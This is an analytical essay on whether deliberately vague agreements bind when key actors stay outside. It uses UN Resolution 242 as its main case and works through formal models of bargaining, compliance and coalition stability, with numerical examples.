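# Whether deliberately vague agreements bind when key actors stay outside

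## What a deliberately vague agreement is, and what it means for it to bind

Parties that want incompatible things sometimes agree by choosing words that each can read in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state in the 1970s. Peace accords, climate treaties and company pledges have all used it. But a party that never accepted its rival's reading may not have bound itself to anything, and this doubt matters most when the agreement becomes hard to keep and important actors have stayed out of it.

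A much-studied case is *Resolution 242 (1967)*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 November 1967. In June of that year, Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in a six-day war. The resolution set out a trade of "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict" for an end to belligerency and respect for every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories".

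### The missing article

The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Twenty-Second Year, 1382nd Meeting* (1967) records the disagreement. Before the vote, India's representative said that his government understood the draft to mean withdrawal from all the territories, listed them, and said that India would vote on that understanding. All fifteen members then voted in favour. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, who took part in the meeting without a vote, replied that India was adding words that the drafters had deliberately left out so as to be "non-prejudicial to the negotiating position of all parties". The Soviet delegate then said that the Soviet Union had voted for the text as India interpreted it.

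The two readings were closer than the rhetoric suggested. India did not rule out mutual territorial adjustments, and Eban spoke of boundaries that the parties would agree on, so both sides could accept a negotiated border that differed from the old one. They disagreed about what the missing article meant if no agreement came, and therefore about which side could wait. On the Indian reading Israel still had to withdraw completely, while on the Israeli reading it could stay on the ceasefire lines until there was a peace treaty.

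France's delegate thought the equally authentic French version settled the matter, since it refers to withdrawal "des territoires occupés". The Center for Israel Education's *November 22, 1967* answers that French needs an article before the noun, so the article proves nothing. That answer is not quite decisive either, because "de territoires occupés" is also possible French.

Several delegations had tried to write a clear sentence. McHugo's *Resolution 242*, a 2002 law article that argues for full withdrawal, reconstructs the drafting partly from British archives. Drafts from the Latin American states, from India, Mali and Nigeria, and from the Soviet Union all included the word "all". Nigeria's delegate conceded that the draft he had co-sponsored lacked one thing, the parties' readiness to work with a UN envoy under its terms. The American draft had neither "all" nor "the". It also lacked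 any statement against acquiring territory by war, and that omission worried the Arab governments.

Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, started from the American wording and added "in the recent conflict" and a preamble on the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". Eban protested that the first addition created "a mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map", but he failed to get either addition removed. McHugo relays the Israeli UN ambassador's account that Caradon also tried to insert "the" but gave up under American and Israeli pressure. So each side blocked the other's clear version and accepted some phrases it disliked.

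The result was fragile. When Caradon introduced his text on 16 November, he told the UN Security Council that full agreement between the two sides might be too much to hope for. On the day of the vote, he warned that adding or removing anything would destroy its balance. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, held back an amendment on limiting the arms race because he feared that any change might cause the text to fail, even though the Soviet draft shared that goal.

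Lawyers still argue about what the members meant. McHugo counts ten of the fifteen who stated or implied during the debate that Israel had to leave all the territories, and none who stated the opposite. Four of the ten, including Britain, only implied it. The Center for Online Judaic Studies' *November 22, 1967 UN Resolution 242* reproduces later remarks by Caradon and by George Brown, the British foreign secretary in 1967, that the text did not demand a return to the old lines. McHugo fairly warns that people who speak after the event may have new purposes, but this also weakens his own evidence that Caradon privately reassured Arab diplomats, which comes from a historian who relied heavily on memoirs and interviews.

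Lapidoth (2011) instead reads the resolution as a duty to negotiate in good faith toward agreed boundaries, with the extent of withdrawal left to the talks. Forty years after the vote, Lynk, in *Conceived in Law*, still found three readings in use: complete withdrawal, minor revision of the borders, and permission to keep some of the land.

### Ambiguous, vague and general words

In everyday speech "vague" covers any unclear wording. Linguists separate three properties, and Resolution 242 happens to contain all of them.

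A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Territories occupied in the recent conflict" can mean all of those territories or only some. A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary, so that reasonable readers can disagree about which cases it covers. The resolution calls for a "just settlement of the refugee problem", but nobody can say exactly how many refugees must return, or how much compensation they must receive, for a settlement to be just. A term is general when it covers a broad category, whether or not its boundary is sharp. "International waterways" covers both canals and straits without naming any. McHugo asks whether the waterways "in the area" might include the Strait of Hormuz or the Bosphorus. That doubt comes from the vagueness of "area" rather than the generality of "waterways".

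One phrase can have more than one of these properties. Someone who reads the withdrawal clause as "some of the territories" still has to say which ones and who decides, so resolving the ambiguity this way leaves the clause vague. McHugo argues from this that the clause means "all", on the ground that good faith requires a clear meaning wherever the words allow one. That argument is weaker because Eban publicly told the Council, within minutes of the vote, that the omission was intentional.

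Constructive ambiguity is the deliberate use of unclear wording to reach an agreement that clear wording would prevent. Despite the name, the wording can also be vague or general. A drafting slip does not count, because nobody intended it. Nor does a broad word that all the parties understand in the same way, because they could have agreed on a clearer one. A general rule can extend to things that nobody foresaw, while a vague rule invites disputes over them. A controlled experiment with national security lawyers has tested this difference.

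### Where binding force comes from

Caradon told the Council that "it is only the resolution that will bind us". This was legally doubtful at the time, because the Council appears to have acted under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which ordinarily yields recommendations. The Soviet Union and the Arab states nevertheless held that the text was binding from the start. McHugo argues that it became binding later, when the Council called on the parties in Resolution 338 (1973) to implement it, and when Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) wrote it into the Oslo Accords of the 1990s. But legal status alone gives a government little reason to make a large sacrifice, so some other source of pressure is needed.

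Binding force can come from a court or regulator with the power to fix a meaning and impose a penalty. Vague wording then makes it less easy for a party to avoid its obligations, because someone without a stake in the matter decides what the words mean. Resolution 242 provided for a Special Representative to promote agreement between the states and for the Secretary-General to report on his progress, but it set up no such court or regulator.

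Pressure can also come from the other parties, who may retaliate by withholding their side of the bargain. Under the resolution, Israel could withhold land, and the Arab states could withhold recognition and peace. But the resolution did not set the order in which they had to act. Eban said that Israel would move from the ceasefire lines only within a lasting peace. Mahmoud Riad, for the United Arab Republic (as Egypt then called itself), said that full withdrawal was the first step toward peace. Each side could therefore withhold its half and say it was waiting for the other to comply, and retaliation cannot enforce an agreement if the parties cannot tell it apart from the original breach.

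Concern for reputation can also lead a government or company to keep its word, because allies, voters, customers or its own staff would punish a breach, provided they could recognise it. Vague wording makes breaches harder to recognise, and it can also make compromise harder. Dajani concludes in *Forty Years Without Resolve* that the ambiguities and omissions of Resolution 242 denied leaders the political cover they needed for compromise. A leader who gives up land under a clear duty can tell voters there was no choice, but under Resolution 242 an Israeli prime minister's opponents could always answer that the text required less.

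An agreement is called self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it even though no outside authority can compel them to. Compliance then depends on retaliation and reputation.

### Ways of being outside

Syria's delegate told the Council that his government did not accept the draft. He also objected that the Palestinians, whom he called the party directly concerned, were absent from the debate and appeared in the text only as a refugee problem. Syria and the Palestinians were outsiders, which here means actors that have not joined an agreement but whose conduct affects whether it achieves its aim. An actor can later stop being an outsider, as the PLO did when it accepted the resolution at Oslo.

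A leaver is a party that openly withdraws, as North Korea did in 2003 when it announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Defection means breaking the agreement, usually in secret, while remaining a party to it. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but went on developing them.

The parties that remain in an agreement cannot accuse an outsider of breaking a promise it never made. A party that leaves gives them notice, so they can adjust. One that defects secretly keeps benefiting from their restraint until someone finds out. Vague wording also lets a party stay in, openly do what it wanted to do anyway, and call it compliance. A party that can do this avoids both the diplomatic consequences of leaving and the risk of exposure.

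### Three meanings of "the agreement held"

Saying that an agreement held can mean that the text survived, that nobody found a party in breach, or that the parties changed their conduct because of it. Resolution 242 clearly held in the first sense. McHugo wrote in 2002 that all parties accepted it as the basis for a settlement, and the Security Council cited it again that year. Its effect on conduct is much harder to see. Dajani judged that the mediation it set up was too weak for the task, and that the resolution's ambiguities encouraged hard bargaining and left it unclear what accepting the resolution meant.

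Two more terms help keep these meanings apart. Compliance is conduct that matches what the agreement requires under a stated reading. Israel's withdrawal from Sinai after its 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, taken by itself, was partial compliance if the resolution meant "all the territories" and could count as full compliance if it meant "some". Depth is how much an agreement changes what its parties would otherwise have done.

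Compliance and depth can diverge widely. Suppose a state would catch 100 tonnes of fish a year without a treaty.

| What the treaty requires | Catch under the treaty | Breach | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish responsibly", with each state as its own judge | 100 tonnes | None | None |
| Catch no more than 110 tonnes | 100 tonnes | None | None |
| Catch no more than 60 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 10 tonnes over | 30 tonnes less |

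Only the treaty that the state breaks saves any fish. The limit of 110 tonnes is precise, but it saves no more fish than the duty to fish responsibly, so clear wording does not guarantee depth.

Other treaties can be empty in the same way as the first. A judge who settles on one reading limits a party to the actions that reading permits. A party that may choose for itself can defend any action permitted by at least one reading that others would accept as reasonable. If the wording is so loose that these actions include everything the party might want to do, no one can show a breach. Nobody has a reason to repeal the text or walk out, because it never stops anyone from doing what they want, so it may survive for decades. Such an agreement holds in the first two senses but not in the third, because everyone acts as they would have without it.

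Resolution 242 does rule something out. All three readings that Lynk lists involve some withdrawal, so none allows keeping every captured territory for ever. But the Syrian delegate complained during the debate that the draft set no time limit for withdrawal and no method for ensuring it. A duty with no deadline is compatible with almost any conduct today. The lack of a deadline may have done as much as the missing "the" to keep the resolution from constraining anyone.

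A state's conduct can change after it signs an agreement without the agreement having caused the change. If a state that already planned to catch 60 tonnes signs the treaty with the limit of 60, its compliance is perfect and the treaty's depth, for that state, is zero. Crediting an agreement with conduct that its parties would have chosen anyway is called a selection effect. The return of Sinai raises the same problem. Egypt and Israel made peace after another war, in 1973, and with heavy American mediation, so we cannot tell from a record of who complied whether they would have reached the same terms without Resolution 242.

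No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Formal models can show whether self-interested parties could ever keep a vague agreement, and under what assumptions, but not how often those assumptions are true. Court and regulatory decisions show how courts and regulators interpret unclear words, though only a minority of disputes get that far. Experiments are the best guide to cause because they can vary the wording and hold everything else fixed, but their stakes are artificial. Statistical comparisons cover many real agreements and are subject to selection effects throughout. Case histories can follow conduct over years as costs rise and members leave, but there are few of them and each has many possible explanations. AI safety agreements, from company pledges such as the White House Accord of September 2026 to declarations between states, are the most relevant to current policy and have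 the shortest record.

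## Models of why opposed parties agree on vague words

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes unless a member objects. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement defines the term in nearly those words. Because any member can block a proposal, the wording has to be tolerable to the most reluctant member.

### A word that three countries can sign

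In an invented example, three countries share a river and want to set the pollution level, on a gauge from 0 to 100, at which factories must stop discharging waste. Country A, which is downstream, accepts any threshold from 0 to 40. Country B accepts 30 to 70. Country C, which has most of the factories, accepts 60 to 100.

A and B could settle on 35, and B and C could settle on 65, but no number is acceptable to both A and C. Under majority rule, B would choose which of them to side with, and the other would be outvoted or stay outside. Under consensus, the three countries can't agree on a number, but they can still agree that factories must stop when pollution is "harmful". All three sign, though A takes "harmful" to begin at 35, B at 50 and C at 80.

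This agreement has some content, because all three interpretations require factories to stop above 80 and allow them to continue below 35. The parties disagree only about the levels in between. If nobody can overrule C, its factories stop at 80. The treaty has no depth for C if it would have stopped there anyway.

The countries could instead have written down three thresholds, 35 for A, 50 for B and 80 for C. As long as each country judges itself, they would act the same way. But the list would show A's voters how much less C had promised. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) cites earlier work by Goldstein and Martin for the point that vague language helps conceal who gains and who loses from an agreement. The list would also settle the argument in C's favour. With the vague word, A can keep insisting that C's factories should stop at 35, much as both sides maintained their claims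 after the vote on Resolution 242.

### What the open question costs later

The example so far does not include time. Suppose the agreement is worth v = 10 to each country, but with probability q the gauge reading later falls in the disputed range, and the resulting dispute costs each country d = 20 in lost trade and legal fees. Signing is then worth 10 − 20q on average, compared with 0 for no agreement. That is 4 at q = 0.3 and −2 at q = 0.6, and the countries break even at q = 0.5.

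A government might sign even at q = 0.6, because the benefits begin at once and the dispute comes later, perhaps under another government. A minister who counts future costs at half their size values the deal at 10 − 0.6 × 10, which is 4 again, so a vague deal can suit the minister but be bad for the country.

The economists Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2006) derive the same subtraction more formally in *Lost in Translation*, which models two people who want to share a risk but may read their contract differently. For a party that minds neither risk nor ambiguity, the contract's value equals its value with clear terms minus the expected cost of disputes.

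In one illustration, Rowena and Colin draw a card. Rowena receives 1 if it is white and Colin receives 1 if it is black. Both dislike risk, so they would like the winner to give half to the loser. But some cards shade from black to white, and Rowena looks only at the top of the card while Colin looks only at the bottom. When a card is black at the top and white at the bottom, each sincerely believes that the other has won and owes them half.

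The contract's benefit rises with their dislike of risk and falls with the share of cards that are mixed. Sometimes they are better off signing nothing. For example, suppose one card in five is mixed, and an extra unit of money matters twice as much to someone who has nothing as to someone who already has one unit. The condition Grant and colleagues derive then implies that even a tiny contract is a mistake if a dispute costs each person more than 1.5 units for every unit separating their claims.

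Grant and colleagues also consider letting the pair spend some effort before signing to learn about the mixed cards and write clearer terms. This is sensible when the effort is smaller than the losses from the disputes it prevents. For the three countries on the river, it would prevent an agreement, because any attempt to define "harmful" would reveal that no number is acceptable to both A and C. This limits how much the model can explain about diplomacy. Grant and colleagues deliberately leave out opportunism and study honest misunderstandings, so they account well for the harm that unclear terms cause. Their parties accept unclear terms because the available clear ones would share less of the risk, not because they want the terms to be unclear.

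The later paper *A Matter of Interpretation* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2009) adds a third possible colour, red, which both people always recognise. They may still disagree about whether a card is white or black. If they worry enough that the other's reading will prevail, they agree to treat white and black alike. Rowena pays Colin 1 if the card is red, and Colin pays Rowena a half if it isn't. "Not red" is a more general term than "black", and both can tell when it applies. They share less risk under this agreement, but they have no disputes over its meaning.

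The paper applies the same reasoning to a supplier and a builder who would agree that a delivery had failed but not on how much the failure cost. They may do better to agree on a sum in advance. The equivalent on the river might be a set payment whenever a country discharges more than 80, which all three already call harmful.

Grant and colleagues discuss other research in which the ambiguity is deliberate. Board and Chung model a contract in which one party is aware of more possibilities than the other and can draft ambiguous terms that will favour it later. The less aware party may foresee this and refuse to sign. The same could happen in treaty talks between a large foreign ministry and a small one, although the small one may have more to lose by refusing.

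The loss from a dispute, set at 20 in the expression 10 − 20q, can differ between parties, and a change in power would show up there. Suppose C grows richer and finds other trading partners, so that a dispute now sets it back only 5. At q = 0.6, the agreement is worth 10 − 5 × 0.6 = 7 to C and still −2 to A. Although the text has not changed, C can now insist on its reading every time and still benefit from the agreement, while A has to give way, accept the loss from a dispute or leave.

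### Bargaining harder because the deal will last

In a footnote, Grant and colleagues suggest that one could treat a dispute over terms as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides bear costs until one gives in. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, places such a contest before the agreement. He argued that almost every international problem involves choosing terms and then preventing cheating, contrary to a common view among political scientists that these are two separate kinds of problem.

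His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. In the bargaining phase, each state decides how long to hold out for its favourite, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. When one gives in, the enforcement phase begins. This is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains in the short run by cheating while the other complies, but both do worse if both cheat. If either state catches the other cheating, cooperation ends permanently.

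A state keeps the deal under these rules if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − s)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond, a is the yearly gain from cheating while the other side complies, c is the yearly loss when cooperation breaks down, and s is the state's yearly benefit from the deal. The two states' benefits add up to 1, and the condition must hold for both states.

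Suppose, for illustration, that a = 2, c = 1 and r = 0.1. A state with an equal share, s = 0.5, keeps the deal if the other side would detect cheating within about 6.9 years. With a share of only 0.2, the limit drops to about 5.1 years, because a state with poor terms has less to lose. A state that cares more about the future has a lower r, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Up to this point, Fearon agrees with earlier theorists, who held that a long "shadow of the future" makes cooperation more likely.

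He parts from them over the bargaining phase. If the two deals differ by an amount g, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, the expected wait before one side gives in is

g / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − g])

In this formula, a lower discount rate r makes the expected wait longer. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades, and cares about those decades, gains more from better terms and loses less by waiting a year for the benefits. In Fearon's example, with g = 1, costs of 5 on each side and a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected wait is one year, and the states reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the formula gives an expected wait of two years, and the chance of agreement within a year falls to about 39 percent. These figures describe the slowest pattern of play that the model allows.

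World trade talks fit this reasonably well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came only as the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. The next big dispute of this kind, over farm subsidies in the Uruguay Round, outlasted three such deadlines. Fearon thinks governments bargained so hard because they expected the results to bind them. He admits that he cannot test the idea properly, because nobody has a good measure of how much a government cares about the future. Instead, he compares agreements by how long the parties expect them to last. He notes that border disputes, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, drag on, while central banks quickly agree to support a currency for a few months.

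The model also allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually settle on something in between. In standard models where both sides know each other's position, they do so immediately. When each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, long standoffs can occur, but theorists have not found a general result. If compromise were easy, parties in Fearon's situation would have no use for vague words. This doesn't apply to the countries on the river, because no compromise number lies within both A's range and C's.

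Fearon's model does not include vagueness, but it seems natural to infer from it that vague wording lets parties sign sooner and makes their agreement harder to enforce. If the parties can leave a clause open, less depends on the moment of signing, so g shrinks. In Fearon's example, halving g to 0.5 cuts the expected wait from a year to a little under six months. Vagueness probably also increases Δ, because a state that suspects cheating must first win an argument about what counts as cheating. With the invented numbers above, if that argument takes eight years, even an equal deal fails the enforcement condition.

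Fearon mentions vague agreements only once, and explains them differently. When states expect that no deal could be enforced, he writes, they may "'commit' to vague agreements for various political purposes", or adopt a framework to structure further talks. On this account the words are vague because they do not matter much, whereas the inference just drawn was that they matter too much for anyone to concede. One can sometimes tell which explanation applies by how hard the parties fought over the drafting. Diplomats who spend months on one article, as they did over Resolution 242, presumably expect it to have consequences, if only as a starting position in later talks.

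Consensus rules probably strengthen the incentive to use vague wording. Fearon points out that in talks among several states, a state that holds out risks being left out of a deal among the rest, which encourages it to settle. When the talks on the Single European Act stalled over Britain, the French and German leaders kept raising the prospect of a free trade area of their own. In a body where any member can block a decision, the others can carry out that threat only by making a deal outside it. A member that holds out therefore has less to fear, and the rest have more reason to look for wording it can accept.

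In this model, a powerful state is one with little to lose from non-cooperation (a low c). If c falls from 1 to 0.5 for the state whose share is 0.2, it keeps the deal only if others would catch it cheating within about 3.3 years, down from 5.1. Fearon notes that such shifts can reopen the bargaining even after an agreement is in force. The stronger state has to demand new terms, cheat or leave if the text is precise, but it can reinterpret the old terms if the text is vague. Its partners may find reinterpretation both easier to live with and harder to resist than an open demand.

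### States that cannot all deliver the same thing

C may read "harmful" loosely because it has few inspectors and old factories. Kassab and Zaki model environmental treaties between countries that differ in this way. Each country has an institutional capacity that the others cannot observe, and a country with more capacity cuts pollution further with the same effort. A moderator, who represents the interests of the agreement, works with the negotiators to set the agreement's precision, a, between 0 and 1. The moderator wants to reduce pollution but also to avoid visible breaches, which make the agreement look insignificant. Each government then chooses a policy, and a pivotal voter decides whether the country ratifies.

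The government weighs its voters' wishes against its reputation abroad, and it settles on

p = (1 − γ)p₀ + γp* − γλ, where γ = ar / (1 + ar)

In this formula, p₀ is the effort the country would make on its own, p* is the effort that would be best for the members jointly, λ is the country's capacity, and r is now the weight the government puts on its reputation. If the text is completely vague, a and γ are both zero and the country does what it would have done without a treaty. The table uses invented values: p₀ = 1, p* = 10 and an average capacity of λ = 0.

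| Precision of the text (a) | Effort when reputation matters (r = 1) | Effort when it matters less (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

When r = 1, even a perfectly precise text moves the country only halfway to the joint optimum, because embarrassment is the only penalty. Kassab and Zaki suggest that r falls when lobbies at home gain influence, so the last column shows the effect of such a shift. Effort drops sharply under both the half-vague and the precise text. Precision lets other governments see the shortfall more clearly, but this helps only while the government that falls short cares what they think.

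Kassab and Zaki find that whether a vague text attracts more members than a precise one depends on the capacity of the negotiating states. Capable states join partly to raise the standard for everyone else, and a vague text gives them little hope of doing so. Precision therefore increases participation if most of the states are capable. If many are weak, or capacity is spread evenly, a precise text reduces participation because it requires more of members. In the evenly spread case, the model also predicts a vaguer text the more the moderating organisation cares about the embarrassment of visible breaches relative to pollution itself.

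They test the model on five agreements from 1980 to 2018: the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They score each from 0 to 2 on six features, including numerical targets, monitoring and sanctions. Their scores add up to 10 out of 12 for both Kyoto and Montreal, 5 for Paris, and 4 for each of the other two. Some of the scoring is hard to follow. Paris scores 0 for incentives to developing countries, although its Article 9 requires developed countries to provide them with finance.

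Kassab and Zaki find that countries were less likely to ratify vague agreements, and that ratifying vague agreements was associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. The ratification result is weak evidence. They score each country by multiplying an agreement's vagueness by 1 if the country has ratified it and by 0 if it has not, so the variable that is supposed to explain ratification is partly made out of ratification. Their equation for all five agreements together accounts for 98.6 percent of the variation, a fit so close that it looks like a result of how they built the variable. The ratification result also seems to conflict with a study of 211 environmental treaties by Bernauer and colleagues, which Kassab and Zaki cite and which found that precise obligations deterred countries from joining.

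The emissions result has other weaknesses. It is statistically significant in the smaller of two samples, with 2,669 observations, but not in the larger one, with 5,291. Two of the five agreements regulate chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so there is no obvious reason why their wording should affect carbon dioxide emissions. The result could also reflect a selection effect, because governments that planned to emit more may have preferred vague agreements. The model offers useful reasoning about why capable states might dislike vague texts, but this test adds little support for it.

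### Agreeing on cases and agreeing on principles

In all these models, the parties have fixed preferences and keep an agreement only while it benefits them financially or protects their reputation. Legal and political philosophers have asked whether people who disagree deeply can agree on a better basis than this.

In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about why. Judges with opposed views of free speech may all agree that the state cannot jail a certain speaker, and a narrow ruling lets them say so without settling whose theory is right. Sunstein thought this was a virtue, since it lets people live together without defeating each other's deepest beliefs. He also recognised the reverse, where the drafters of a constitution may all accept a principle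 such as equality but disagree about which cases it covers.

Constructive ambiguity usually settles the theory and leaves particular cases open. Sunstein's defence of narrow rulings is a poor defence of it, because judges who rule narrowly decide the case in front of them and leave the theory open. The countries on the river have agreed that harmful pollution must stop, but they have left open every case between 35 and 80, which are the cases in which somebody will have to close a factory. Above 80 they do have the kind of agreement Sunstein praised, since A wants to protect its fisheries and C its own drinking water, and neither needs to accept the other's reason.

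If power shifts and C becomes dominant, it still has its own reason to stop at 90, because its people drink the water. But neither its own interests nor the word "harmful" gives it a reason to stop at 60. Agreement on cases can outlast a change in power if each party's separate reason survives the change, though a new filtration plant could remove C's reason.

The political philosopher John Rawls made this kind of shift the test of whether an agreement is stable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he distinguished a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus. A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps because it is the best available under the present balance of forces. His model for it was a treaty between two states with opposed aims, and his main historical example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold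 the true faith, so each side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough to do without it. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles for their own moral reasons, and would continue to do so even if their own group came to dominate.

By this test, most of the agreements described so far are examples of a modus vivendi. States in Fearon's model comply because they fear retaliation, and governments in Kassab and Zaki's comply because they fear embarrassment. Both reasons weaken as a party becomes stronger. However, Rawls was writing about citizens who share a constitution, and it is unclear how far governments or companies can have the kind of lasting moral commitments he had in mind.

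Rawls did think that a truce could grow into something firmer. People who at first put up with liberal institutions because they had no better choice might see them work, come to trust one another, and adjust their other beliefs to fit. If something similar happened on the river, C's engineers might begin to treat clean water as part of doing their job well, and C's reading of "harmful" might move down from 80 even as its power grew. Vague wording would let C tighten its practice without amending the treaty, but C could just as easily drift up toward 100. Sunstein and Rawls help explain what would determine the direction, but neither offers a way to predict it.

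## Models of compliance when costs rise and some actors stay outside

In the enforcement phase of Fearon's model, the other side always catches a cheat eventually, and only the delay varies. Under a vague agreement, the other parties may see everything a party does and still not agree that it was a breach. A model of compliance therefore needs to include the probability that a breach is recognized as one, as well as the delay in detecting it. It also needs to account for the states that never signed.

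### How much temptation an agreement can withstand

Suppose several parties can cooperate indefinitely, and cooperation is worth v a year to each. A party that breaks the terms gains g at once. With probability p, the others recognise the breach and stop cooperating for good. Otherwise they continue to cooperate, because they missed the breach or couldn't agree that it was one. Each party weights next year's benefits by δ, a number between 0 and 1, the following year's by δ², and so on.

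From next year onward, cooperation is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which adds up to vδ/(1 − δ). A breach puts that sum at risk with probability p, so the party complies if

g ≤ p·v·δ/(1 − δ)

The same limit applies to a party that plans to break the terms every year until the others react, because it faces the same choice each time.

With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, the limit is 9p. Suppose two agreements differ only in their wording. If the others would recognise a breach of the precise one with probability 0.9, its limit is 8.1. If they would recognise a breach of the vague one with probability 0.3, its limit is only 2.7. While the temptation g is 2, the parties keep both agreements, and an observer would see no difference in compliance. If the forbidden activity becomes more profitable and g rises to 4, the parties break the vague agreement and keep the precise one. A good record from years when the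 temptation was small is therefore weak evidence that the parties will comply when it is large.

Patience can partly make up for vagueness. At g = 4, parties would keep even the vague agreement if δ were above about 0.93. For a government with δ = 0.8, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election, the limits are 3.6 for the precise agreement and 1.2 for the vague one, so at g = 4 it would break both.

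In a study of environmental treaties written after the Rio conventions of 1992, FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives the version of this condition in which everyone recognises every breach (p = 1). In its main example, identical countries share a pollution problem, and the condition reduces to δ ≥ 1/2 for any number of countries. This looks encouraging, because few governments discount next year by as much as half.

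The study then explains why the threat behind the condition is doubtful. After a breach, all parties, including the injured ones, would do better to forgive it and start again. A party that foresees this will not believe that cooperation would end for good. If it expects the others to return after five years, the limits in the example fall from 8.1 and 2.7 to 3.3 and 1.1, and neither agreement holds when g = 4.

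### Accusations against parties that complied

Vague wording also leads to accusations against parties that kept the terms as they understood them. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) provides the standard model of punishment when no one has cheated, using the example of a cartel. Each firm agrees to limit its output to keep the price high. The firms cannot see each other's output, so they watch the market price, which may fall because one of them secretly overproduced or only because customers bought less. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before cooperating again.

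In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. If the firms stopped reacting to low prices, each could overproduce without being punished, so they have to keep starting price wars even though they know low demand is the cause.

To carry the idea over to treaties, let f be the chance that an accusation ends cooperation in a year when everybody has complied. The compliance condition becomes

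g ≤ (p − f)·v·δ / [1 − δ(1 − f)]

The difference p − f matters because retaliation deters a breach only if a breach makes retaliation more likely. With f = 0.05, the limit for the precise agreement falls from 8.1 to 5.3, and the limit for the vague one from 2.7 to 1.6. The vague agreement now fails even at g = 2. This comparison favors the vague agreement, since vague wording would probably raise f as well as lower p.

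Because accusations can be false, the parties have a reason to prefer short suspensions, which do less damage when nobody was at fault but also deter less. Under the precise agreement with f = 0.05, deterring a breach takes a four-year suspension when g = 2 and an eleven-year suspension when g = 4. The agreement would be worth 10 to each party if nobody made false accusations, but it is worth about 8.7 with four-year suspensions and about 7.6 with eleven-year suspensions. Rising costs can therefore make an agreement less valuable even to parties that keep complying.

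The parties can also ask less of one another. Green and Porter note that a well-designed cartel gives up some profit in normal times, because firms that are less tempted to cheat need fewer and shorter price wars. For a treaty, this means shallower commitments, which may be the only way to keep it in force if the parties cannot make the wording clearer.

All the firms in the cartel see the same price, so they start and end each price war together. Parties to a vague text lack such a shared signal and may be unable to tell retaliation from the original breach, as under Resolution 242. A joint body that issued a single verdict would help even if it were sometimes wrong, because the parties could all react to the same verdict.

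In the model in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2023), vagueness can prolong an agreement. The agreement favours one of two parties, but neither knows which. They learn from how disputes turn out, and a party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that it is losing. Vagueness delays exit by slowing this learning, while precedent speeds the learning up. The paper's example is the United States, which came to see World Trade Organization rulings as unfair to it and disabled the dispute system it had helped to create.

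This is consistent with the compliance condition, because whether an agreement survives is a separate question from whether it changes conduct. Bowen and colleagues also find that such agreements can last too long or end too soon.

### Who stays when anyone may leave

In the models discussed so far, every actor that matters is a party to the agreement. The economist Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied how many states would join a self-enforcing agreement. He looked for agreements that no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

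In the simplest version, ten identical states can each contribute to a common good, for instance by closing a polluting plant. A contribution costs the contributing state c and gives all ten states a benefit of 1 each. States first decide whether to join. The members then contribute only if doing so makes them better off as a group.

Let c be 3.5. Three members would each receive 3 and pay 3.5, so they would do nothing. Four members each receive 4 and pay 3.5, for a gain of 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. A fifth state receives 4 without paying. As a member it would receive 5 and pay 3.5, for a gain of only 1.5, so it prefers to remain outside. A coalition of five would lose a member for the same reason.

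Now suppose c rises to 4.5. Each of the four members would give up 4.5 to gain 4, so they stop contributing, and all ten states are left with nothing. Nobody has cheated, and the agreement's wording may have been clear. The model allows a new coalition of five to form, since each member would gain 0.5, but it doesn't show how long that would take or which outsider would stop free riding and join.

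| Cost of contributing (c) | Stable number of members | Gain to all ten states | Gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

Membership is nearly complete only in the last row, where there is little to gain. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, traces this linear version to later work by Barrett and by Alistair Ulph, and gives the general rule that the stable coalition is the smallest one whose members find it worthwhile to contribute. Its size equals the cost of a contribution divided by the contributor's own benefit from it, rounded up here to a whole number of states.

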